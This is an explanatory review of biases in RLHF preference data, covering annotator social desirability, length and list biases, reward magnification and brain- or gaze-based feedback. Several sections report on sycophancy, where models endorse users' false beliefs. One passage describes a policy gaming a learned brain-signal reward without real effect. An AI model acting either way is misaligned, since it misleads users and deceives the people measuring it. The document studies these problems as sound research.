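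Those separate models could also personalise answers, giving each user responses suited to people like them. This makes sense when people want different things and each knows what they want. It works poorly for people whose choices keep changing, as Keswani and colleagues found when they trained models on individuals' decisions. If two annotators disagree only because they read "helpful" differently, clearer instructions would be a simpler fix. Some parts of an answer should also stay the same for every reader. One tenant may want sympathy and another three curt sentences, but both should be told that the landlord has thirty days to pay them.

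## Social desirability and other biases that annotators share

The tenant's annotator chose answer A partly because she vaguely felt that she ought to like a kind answer. If she alone felt this, her label would have little effect among thousands of others, but if most annotators feel it, their labels add up and the reward model learns to overvalue kindness.

### Why more labels leave a shared bias in place

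Take two answers of equal quality, one warm and one plain. Unbiased annotators would split evenly, but a common liking for warmth raises the share who choose the warm one to 55%. If a developer estimates the unbiased share from $n$ independent labels, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $b$ is the shared bias of 5 points and $p = 0.55$ is the share of labels that go to the warm answer. Only the second term shrinks as labels accumulate. In percentage points, the errors are:

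| Labels | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

After 10,000 labels, almost all of the remaining error is bias. Further labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

Measuring agreement between annotators does not expose a bias they share. Two annotators who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time. If each independently chooses the warmer answer 70% of the time, they agree 58% of the time, so the shared bias looks like reliability. Developers who discard outlying judgments will also tend to discard those of annotators who don't share the bias.

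*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in the structure of the signal. That conclusion holds for more labels of the same kind, but it may not hold for labels that developers collect differently. If an expert rejects an agreeable answer because it is false, that label trains the reward model against sycophancy.

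### Answers that people think they ought to give

Survey researchers have long studied social desirability bias, the shared tendency to give the response that others would approve of. In *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, which is knowingly shading the true answer for an audience, and self-deception, which is sincerely believing a flattering answer. A secret ballot removes the audience, so it should reduce impression management but not self-deception.

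In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau tested how the presence of an interviewer affects what people admit. They asked recent university graduates about sensitive matters such as poor grades, and randomly assigned each graduate to answer a human interviewer by telephone, a recorded voice or a web form. Graduates admitted the most on the web and the least to the interviewer. University records showed that the web answers were also more accurate, so the extra admissions were not simply exaggerations.

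Quality checks catch careless work, but they also remind annotators that someone is judging them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) recruited people with approval rates of at least 99% on earlier tasks for most of their comparisons. They asked for a written justification of each choice and warned that they could not accept work without enough detail or care. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) required a perfect approval record and included answers to the wrong question as attention checks. Commercial developers may also check annotators' choices against written guidelines and against other annotators' choices.

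Suppose the annotator in the tenant example would use answer B if the deposit were hers. She might still choose A as a form of impression management, since a reviewer is less likely to question a vote for the sympathetic answer. Or she might sincerely believe she prefers A because she thinks of herself as a kind person. The dataset would contain the same label in both cases.

Choosing the more polite or cautious answer is not a bias if the guidelines ask for it. The label is misleading if the annotator follows a rule that nobody gave her, or if the developers wanted to know which answer she would use. The risk probably also varies by topic. Few people would be embarrassed to prefer one explanation of a spreadsheet formula to another, but some might be embarrassed by their preferences between answers about race, illness or suicide.

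Some annotators with no opinion could also be giving labels because they want to look good. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They add that the distribution of responses changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, but a forced choice between A and B has no such option.

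### A test on annotators

Researchers could measure impression management directly by giving the same pairs of answers to two randomly assigned groups. They would tell one group that a named reviewer will compare their choices with the guidelines, and assure the other that nobody can trace a choice to a person. Any systematic difference between the groups' choices would show the effect of expecting a review. Self-deception would affect both groups, so researchers would need another method to detect it, such as observing which answers annotators use for their own problems.

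Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues included an unobserved group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' harm ratings leaned in one direction, but this does not show that a wish for approval was the cause. The case for social desirability bias in preference labels therefore rests mainly on the analogy with surveys. The analogy is good because the conditions that produce the bias in surveys are also present in annotation, but it provides no estimate of the effect's size.

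*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) measures the bias in language models instead of people. Three models answered ten questions, on topics such as refugees and gun regulation, as if they were 5,441 American survey respondents. Their answers leaned towards the socially approved options. Rewording the questions, partly by asking what "this respondent" would think, brought two of the models closer to the human results, but most of the improvements did not generalise beyond the ten questions. The study used the human answers as its standard, so if the real respondents had also adjusted their answers to be more socially acceptable, it would have counted those answers as correct.

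*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) used three language models to label tweets. Zephyr labelled 73% of offensive tweets as inoffensive, while Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. All three models understated opposition to abortion. With neutral instructions, their estimates of the share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 28% to 44%, while the true share was 67.5%. No wording of the instructions corrected these errors consistently.

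Kotte treats both too much leniency and too much severity as social desirability bias. An explanation that fits opposite errors is hard to refute, and the three models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause by comparing them. The results matter to developers who replace annotators with models, but they don't show how people label.

### The annotator's state of mind

A shared bias could also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress changes what annotators reward. After weeks of reading about abuse and self-harm, for example, annotators might come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and at length before offering practical help. Annotators who work for the same company under the same conditions could all develop similar preferences.

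They argue that the drift would survive averaging. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from people in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by $f\delta$, however many labels there are. If 20% of labels come from stressed annotators and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward gap moves by $\log(0.53/0.47)$, about 0.12.

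Shared conditions would also make this shift hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Because labels within a group partly repeat the same information, the standard formula for clustered samples makes the 1,000 annotators equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. The random error in the share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. A developer could easily miss a 3-point shift, but a model trained on the labels would still learn it.

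All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and an audit method, but they say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference annotators. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their most direct prediction is that annotators come to like unconditional validation more as they are exposed to more distressing material, but only companies hold the records needed to test it.

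The researchers also plan a pilot study of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each version would answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. The researchers would measure how quickly and how strongly each answer validates the user, to test whether these measurements are reliable. The pilot could not show that stressed annotators caused any pattern it finds, and GPT-4o, rather than a person, rated the newly generated comparisons behind one of the three versions.

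The proposal is still useful because it can be tested. It loses support if annotators' choices stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. A company with timestamps and annotator identities could check this now. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators would not be a substitute, because those labels would contain the same bias.

### Length, confidence and lists

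The evidence is better for biases towards features that researchers can count or change in the text. Length was one of the first such features studied. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF with a reward based only on answer length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting model. The result came from early models and benchmarks, but it showed that a higher score after RLHF could largely reflect longer answers.

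Hosking and colleagues tested how a confident tone affects annotators' judgments. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid the instructions from the annotators. One group of annotators rated quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error. Annotators often missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

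Assertiveness correlated with the quality rating at 0.68, though part of this may be because good answers sound more assured. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence because it uses an independent standard, but the researchers who set that standard also designed the study and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and it would be worthwhile to repeat the study with current models because their errors are harder to spot.

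The same study found that annotators' other impressions of an answer still partly influence their accuracy ratings, even when they rate accuracy separately. When an answer addressed the wrong question, annotators marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Annotators seem to find more faults in answers they dislike.

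In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined formatting, length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from a widely used training collection, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%. These percentages may not reflect human taste alone, because the collection includes pairs that language models wrote and scored.

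Answers with lists may also be better in other ways, so the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and keep the rest the same. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. They then compared the majority judgment with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall.

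The human results suggest that reward models may not simply copy annotators' biases. On average across the five features, exaggerating a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices ($-0.12$) and a positive correlation with a reward model's choices ($+0.36$). The exception was lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did.

Two details weaken the contrast. Participants could declare a tie, and the disagreement formula counts anything short of a majority for the altered version as a vote against it. The exaggerated features may also have been more noticeable than they are in ordinary answers. Even so, part of the bias probably comes from the reward model learning to reward features that accompany good answers without making them better, such as technical terms or the closing phrase "I hope this helps".

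A preference for a feature such as numbered lists is a bias only when annotators or reward models favour the feature where it doesn't improve the answer. A numbered list helps a tenant who has to write a letter and gather photographs, but it would be out of place in a condolence message.

### Agreement with the user

The early evidence for sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026).

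Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tendency in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a response, and for each one they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but a policy trained with a reward model that favors agreement on a third of them will still learn to give in often.

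Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people had little preference for open flattery. They chose the sycophantic version of an answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. These pairs tested effusive agreement with opinions, not the endorsement of factual errors, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding. It suggests that replacing human annotators with a model could make sycophancy worse.

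Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why an annotator might reward agreement with a false belief. She may want to spare the user embarrassment, which would be close to social desirability bias. Or she may share the false belief and choose the answer she thinks is right. They conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because she then always shares the user's beliefs.

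Their analysis also shows that agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons against each of nine corrections, but only 1% against a tenth, exceptionally clear one. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the Bradley–Terry reward gap is $+0.41$ against each of the nine and $-4.6$ against the tenth, so the average gap is about $-0.1$, and weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

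### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose the reward model gives an extra 0.2 to any answer with a warm opening. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to labels that split 55–45 between otherwise equal answers, which few developers would notice. Training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a warm opening by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, just as it magnified the 60–40 preference for answer A. The result depends on the penalty weight $\beta$:

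| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Warm openings, if 50% before training | Warm openings, if 5% before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 74% |

With $\beta = 0.05$, nearly every answer opens warmly, although 45% of the labels went the other way.

The exponential also magnifies good judgments. If the reward model also gives 0.5 for a correct deadline, a curt answer with the right deadline scores 0.3 higher than a warm answer with the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.05$, that difference multiplies the odds of the curt answer over the warm one by about 400. The policy can earn even more reward by being both warm and correct, so the bias does the tenant little harm.

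The outcome is much worse if annotators cannot recognise the false deadline, because accuracy then adds nothing to the score. The warm answer with the wrong deadline is favoured over the curt answer with the right one by the full factor of 55. A small shared bias is most dangerous when annotators also share the same errors.

Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect with best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They split the questions into those where the reward model scored agreement with the user's error higher and those where it scored correction higher. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second. Optimisation strengthens whichever behaviour the reward model scores higher, and has no built-in tendency towards flattery.

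### Adjusting for length and other features

Developers can estimate how much of a preference comes from length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length and $\gamma$ is the extra reward per token. The developers fit $\gamma$ along with the scores, then leave out the length term when they use the scores. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a 120-token answer A over a 60-token answer B, and the fitted $\gamma$ is 0.005. The 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Length accounts for 0.3 of that gap, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a 53–47 preference.

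This correction works if length is neither valuable in itself nor correlated with anything valuable. But a longer answer to the tenant might include a step that the shorter one omits. Unless the model has a separate measure of completeness, $\gamma$ will capture part of the value of completeness, and the correction will penalise thorough answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) applied a similar correction to the preferences of a language model that acts as judge in an automatic benchmark. The benchmark's correlation with the human rankings on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This shows that the judge weighted length differently from people, but it cannot show whether people also give length too much weight, because their votes were the standard.

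Another option is to add training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original choice. A reward model that learns from these pairs finds the feature only in rejected answers. The share of cases in which the reward models disagreed with people changed as follows:

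| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 |

Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the reward models kept their general ability to pick better answers. The method failed on lists and sycophancy because the models had not favoured these features more than people did, so training against the features moved the models away from human judgment. Developers should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's choices before correcting a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models, so it is unclear how much a policy trained with the corrected models would improve.

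Shapira and colleagues derive a sycophancy penalty, which is subtracted from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 too high, the penalty is 0.2. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model while changing the rest of the policy as little as possible. However, applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Under strong optimisation, a policy could also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

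### Changing how developers ask

Those corrections apply to features that someone has already identified. To reduce social desirability bias, developers would have to change the conditions under which annotators choose. Chapala and colleagues cite survey research in which neutral wording, questions about a third person and assurances of anonymity reduced the bias in human respondents.

Anonymity conflicts with quality control. A developer who cannot link labels to people cannot repeat items to check an annotator's consistency, retrain someone who misread the guidelines, or withhold pay for careless work. As a compromise, the developer could use code names and have an outside company keep the list that matches them to people. This would help only if annotators believed the developer could not identify them, and they may still feel observed if the work they do under a code name affects their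 pay.

An indirect question would ask the annotator which answer most tenants would choose, rather than which one she prefers. She could then vote for B without seeming unkind. But this measures her beliefs about tenants, which may be wrong. If all annotators hold the same stereotype of what tenants want, the indirect question replaces one shared bias with another. Developers could ask half of the annotators each version and investigate the topics on which the results differ. Neither anonymity nor an indirect question would help an annotator notice the false deadline, because her mistake about the law doesn't come from wanting approval. Measuring involuntary signals, such as gaze or brain activity, is another possible way to avoid impression management.

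Blind comparison hides information that should not affect the choice, such as which company's model wrote an answer or what other annotators chose. Developers can also randomise the order of the answers and have someone other than the question's author judge them. Using a different judge would be an easy way to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about sycophancy. But blinding cannot hide an answer's length, confidence or warmth, because annotators have to read the text.

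Developers could rewrite both answers in the same plain style before showing them to annotators, and then collect a separate judgment of the original tone. This would remove the sympathy from A and the curtness from B, so the main difference left would be the deadline, which is ten days in one answer and thirty in the other. An annotator would be more likely to notice that difference and look up the law. The rewriting model could introduce errors, so someone would have to check that it hadn't changed either deadline.

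## Signals recorded while people read

The tenant's annotator decides which answer to choose, but she has much less control over how long her eyes rest on "ten days" or how her brain responds to it. Evidence of this kind is called implicit feedback, because the person does not deliberately give it as a rating. Some researchers hope it can supply what preference labels omit. Their experiments have mainly used four kinds of recording:

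| Recording | What it measures | How soon it follows a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | The position of the cursor | As soon as the hand moves |
| Eye tracking | The point on the screen where the person is looking | As soon as the eyes move |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Within a fraction of a second |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Changes in blood flow at the front of the brain | After 5–7 seconds |

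Each recording is a long series of numbers, so it is less sparse and less discrete than a choice between A and B, but the numbers may have little to do with what the reader thought of the answer.

### Two proposals for training on brain activity

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* starts from the idea that everything people do on purpose, including rating an answer, originates in the brain. A brain recording could therefore contain hesitation or effort that never shows in the rating. The paper proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" (RLHB), which adds a term to the usual objective:

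$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is a number derived from brain regions that respond to value, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

Suppose answer A leads B by 0.41 in the reward model's scores, as in the 60–40 example, and A's warmth gives it a lead of 1 on the brain signal. If the brain signal is weighted by $\alpha = 0.5$, A's total lead rises to 0.91. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exactly optimal policy would then produce A about 8,600 times as often as B, compared with 58 times without the brain signal. The annotator's liking for warmth is counted twice, because it had already influenced her choice.

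The formula also reduces the recording to one number per answer, which discards when the reader reacted and where in the answer. Eye tracking would recover where, and the paper suggests using it to train a reward for each segment of the answer. Developers could also use signs of confidence to decide how much weight a rating gets, and signs of surprise to direct annotators to unexpected answers. Since the policy writes many answers that nobody reads, developers would need a model that predicts the brain's response to new text.

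In 2026, Daniel Furman and colleagues proposed a related scheme, reinforcement learning from brain feedback (RLbF). They argue that RLHF teaches a model what to say but not how its words affect the listener. RLbF treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the listener's mental state keeps changing and the model can only infer it from indirect evidence, in this case decoded EEG.

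The reward in RLbF combines prediction accuracy, "cognitive resonance" and application-specific goals. Developers first fine-tune the language model on examples, then calibrate the models that predict the listener's state, then apply reinforcement learning. Furman and colleagues hypothesise that the language model would keep its communication skills after listeners stopped wearing electrodes. They have built a prototype and outlined an evaluation, but both RLbF and RLHB are still proposals.

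### Mouse movements and gaze

Mouse and gaze tracking are cheaper because they work with equipment people already own. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses recordings of 59 crowdworkers who questioned language models about topics from Wikipedia. About ten times a second, a website stored the cursor's position and a webcam's estimate of where the worker was looking. For 695 questions, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose one.

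The researchers used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict these choices. Its inputs included the length of each answer, the time the worker spent on it and the furthest point she reached. They then used DPO to train eight small language models on the predicted choices. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 10, and the last column shows the gain over the same model before DPO:

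| Source of the preferences | Choices predicted correctly | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Language model given the text, mouse and gaze | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest with gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest with mouse | 62.7% | **0.35** |
| Random forest with mouse and gaze | **64.2%** | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

Mouse and gaze data together raised accuracy from about 55% to 64%, or roughly 60 more correct predictions out of 695. This probably overstates the improvement, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested the classifier on. With all the features, the classifier was right 60.7% of the time.

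The classifier without gaze nearly tripled the training gain, from 0.12 to 0.35. With both signals, the gain was 0.19, which is not clearly better than using the text, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers suspect that the classifier with both signals fitted noise in the gaze data.

Predictions based on the mouse trained better models than the workers' actual choices did, which is also odd. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's confidence scores, which let them use a version of DPO that gave more weight to the more confident predictions. The actual choices had no confidence scores, so they used a different version. But the predictions based on gaze had confidence scores too, and their gain was only 0.11, so the reason for the mouse's advantage remains unclear.

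In a small human check, two workers judged each of one model's answers to 30 prompts. Overall scores rose after training on both signals but not after training on text-based predictions. The workers also found the answers more relevant after training on both signals.

The classifier needs the reader's movements as input, so unlike an ordinary reward model, it cannot score an answer until someone has read it. Developers would therefore have to show people the policy's new answers in every round of training, or train another model to predict how readers would behave.

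### Brain activity during reading

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The recordings combined EEG with eye tracking, so the researchers could attach brain signals to individual words, much as RLHB recommends. They paired the sentences and treated a positive sentence as better than a neutral or negative one. A decoder based on Llama 3 8B then learned to pick the better sentence:

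| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The comparison with noise suggests that the EEG contained relevant information, but most of the accuracy came from the text. Harada and Oseki then used 506 of the decoder's predictions to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. Its reviews became more positive, by about as much as when it was trained with human ratings or with predictions from a decoder that used only the text. The EEG therefore improved the decoder more clearly than it improved the trained model.

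Participants also judged sentiment rather than preference. They read one sentence at a time and decided whether it was positive. This judgment can differ from preference, because someone who enjoys a scathing review can still recognise it as negative.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to ordinary RLHF. Researchers recorded the EEG of twenty-one people while they compared pairs of answers from models that work with images and text. The recordings contained some information about their preferences, and predicted human labels better than labels from an AI. Adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone, although real EEG did better than noise.

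### Images, games and music

Brain signals can also guide a model without retraining it. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), ten people looked at generated images and marked each one satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A decoder predicted their verdicts from EEG with 80.7% accuracy (chance was 50%). When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image model generated another image.

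With the image model Qwen-image-plus, the share of satisfactory images rose from 39% to 80%. This compares the first image with the final one, so part of the improvement may come from more attempts. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, five attempts would include at least one satisfactory image 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a difficult prompt tends to fail again. A better control would be to rewrite the prompts equally often without EEG, or to let people press a button when they were dissatisfied.

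Zhang and colleagues want the interface to help people with severe speech or motor impairments, some of whom could not use the button. Even a rough signal of dissatisfaction could be valuable to these users. All ten participants were healthy, so the accuracy for the intended users is unknown.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain activity with fNIRS from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching task, the program started well and later began to fail. Classifiers estimated how well it was doing from the viewer's brain activity, with an average F1 of 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three. Random guessing would score about 50% and 33% if the levels were equally common.

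The researchers calculated the performance labels by comparing the program's actions with those of ten near-optimal programs, without asking viewers for their opinion of each action. The results suggest that fNIRS signals change when people see a failure, but a person reading a fluent answer that gives a false deadline may not notice the error.

In *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues went further and trained a generative model on a brain signal. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 pieces of music and used the change in alpha waves, an EEG rhythm associated with relaxation, as the reward. The reward model's score for newly generated music rose from about −3 to 9 during training. But when people listened to the generated music, their alpha waves fell with both the trained and the untrained model. They fell slightly less with the trained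 model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.381).

The validation group was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the policy learned to score well on the model of the listener's brain with no clear effect on actual listeners, which illustrates a familiar danger.

### What the decoders learn

Most of these decoders were trained on explicit labels or on a measure of someone else's performance. If the annotator in the tenant example chooses A because she missed the false deadline, a decoder trained on her choice will associate her brain activity with approval of A. Any test that scores the decoder against her choices will then count her mistake as the correct answer.

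This also limits what we can learn from the accuracy figures. They measure how well a signal predicts a choice, but the signal is worth recording only if it adds information the choice lacks. Suppose a hesitation at "ten days" reveals a doubt the annotator ignored when she chose A. A decoder that used the hesitation to predict B would be right about the doubt but marked wrong. Researchers could instead compare the recordings with facts that the label omits, such as errors found by a lawyer or the amount the annotator would pay for a better answer.

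As substitutes for labels, the signals are weak but could still be worth having. If a prediction is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, matching the precision of one correct label takes about

$$\frac{1}{(2a - 1)^2}$$

predictions when opinion is nearly evenly split. At 64% accuracy that is about 13. A website with millions of visitors could collect them easily, while a laboratory with ten people in electrode caps could not. And the errors have to be random. If people move the mouse more over long answers whether they like them or not, more recordings will repeat the same bias.

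### Evidence about strength

An EEG voltage has no fixed value in units of preference, so although it varies continuously, it doesn't directly measure strength of preference. It also depends on the person's skull and the contact between electrode and skin. The RLHB formula assumes that developers can normalise the signal so that an increase of 1 means the same for everyone, a common scale that annotators' ratings already lack.

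In one of the few direct tests, part of the mouse-and-gaze study, workers scored single answers from 1 to 5. A random forest with mouse, gaze and text features explained only about 5% of the variation in their scores. The workers used the scale differently and rarely changed their scores within a session, so the scores were a poor measure of preference strength. The result doesn't support the idea that movements reveal how much someone liked an answer, but it doesn't rule out a better signal.

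A decoder's confidence doesn't measure how strong a preference is either, since a preference can be easy to predict even when the two responses differ by something as trivial as a spelling mistake.

### Evidence about location

Eye tracking has its clearest advantage here because it records which words a person looked at. But the annotator in the tenant example would probably look longer at "ten days" because it seemed wrong, not because they approved of it. Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to spend more time on the answers they liked, so a reward based on reading time could give the false deadline a higher score.

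The models trained on mouse data wrote shorter answers after DPO, with an average length of 203 compared with 229 before. This is some evidence against the concern that they would learn to hold people's attention, since a policy rewarded for that might write longer answers. However, the training used choices between whole answers and gave no extra reward to the words under the cursor.

Layout affects gaze too. Workers looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer and the top middle of the left-hand one. They also moved the mouse differently when they had to scroll, so the cursor followed their gaze much more closely in long answers than in short ones. If a developer credited words according to the attention they received, part of that credit would reflect where the words appeared on the screen.

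Even with perfect eye tracking, a signal may be matched to the wrong sentence, because the annotator may realise that the deadline is too short only when she reaches the next one. EEG records her reaction quickly, but doesn't remove this delay. fNIRS adds a further lag of 5–7 seconds. At four words a second, she has read another 20–28 words by the time the signal appears, which puts her well past the seven-word sentence that caused it.

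The experiments have largely not tested whether these signals can show which part of a text a reader reacted to. Harada and Oseki matched EEG recordings to individual words but used them to score complete sentences. Neupane and colleagues cut each piece of music into seven-second clips and gave every clip the score of the whole listening session, which recreates the credit assignment problem of RLHF. Any method of locating reactions also needs an advantage over asking people to mark the text, which takes them little extra time.

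### Reactions over time

EEG is fast enough to track how a person's reactions change while reading an answer, which is the main reason Furman and colleagues chose it. So far, studies have mostly reduced the recordings to a single judgment of a sentence, an image or a pair of answers. They have not shown that tracking reactions over time trains a better language model than using only the reader's final choice. Recordings made during reading also cannot capture what happens when the reader later acts on the advice.

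Some signals may come from the choice itself. Zhang and colleagues predicted verdicts best from EEG recorded one to two seconds before the button press. They take this as evidence that the decoder detected a judgment rather than finger movement. If so, the person may already have decided by then, and the EEG would reveal the same verdict slightly earlier.

Gaze has a similar ambiguity. A worker who has already chosen response A may reread it to confirm her decision, in which case the extra reading time results from her preference and doesn't show how it formed. Some of the features in the mouse-and-gaze study covered the period when workers were already entering their preferences. To test for this effect, researchers could discard the data recorded after a fixed early point, such as the end of the first reading, and measure how much accuracy remained.

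### Disagreement and differences between people

Gaze data can work well for detecting annotators who did not read the answers, which is one cause of disagreement. This use requires no theory of how attention relates to preference. Chang and colleagues looked for suspicious work using the share of characters that workers had viewed and the amount of gaze data inside the answer boxes. After also checking the workers' written summaries, they removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks.

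These signals are less useful when two careful annotators disagree, because the recordings would not show whether the annotators held different values or interpreted "helpful" differently. The EEG studies also tend to avoid difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues had people judge every image twice and excluded those with inconsistent verdicts, so the 80.7% accuracy applies only to consistent judgments.

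The decoders introduce a new source of disagreement because people's brains and habits differ. Santaniello and colleagues found it hard to apply a classifier to someone whose data was not used to train it. Fine-tuning it on a small sample from that person raised average F1 by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. Developers would therefore need some labelled data from each new annotator, which would reduce the savings.

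A decoder that is more accurate for some readers than for others could also distort the majority. Suppose half of all readers prefer A and half prefer B, but the decoder is right 80% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. It would predict a preference for A in $0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 60\%$ of cases, so an even split would look like a 60–40 majority. The decoder might be less accurate for people who move the mouse less or who have a different reading style.

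### Social desirability

A decoder trained on choices that people made to look kind will reproduce social desirability bias, even if its input is an involuntary signal such as brain activity. An annotator who chooses A to look kind may be unable to fake the corresponding brain activity, but the decoder will treat that activity as a preference for kindness. A decoder that detected the true preference would score worse on held-out labels, which contain the same bias.

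Developers could train the decoder on pairs of answers where people have little reason to hide their preferences, such as two explanations of a spreadsheet formula, and then apply it to answers about illness or race. If its predictions differed from the annotators' choices, the annotators might be hiding their preferences, or their brain activity might simply differ when they read about illness rather than spreadsheets. Researchers would need independent evidence, such as anonymous choices, to tell which explanation was right.

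Recording could make social desirability bias worse. People who know that a webcam or electrode cap is recording them can change where they look or how they move the mouse. Brain signals are harder to control, but they don't distinguish a preference from embarrassment about having it. The film reviews, image prompts and games in these experiments were not designed to test this bias, so the case for using signals to reduce it is still theoretical.

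### Feedback from users' behaviour

Developers can learn from implicit feedback without sensors, using what users do after reading. One reason to do this is that explicit ratings are rare. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also cite earlier research indicating that frequent requests for ratings could make users less satisfied.

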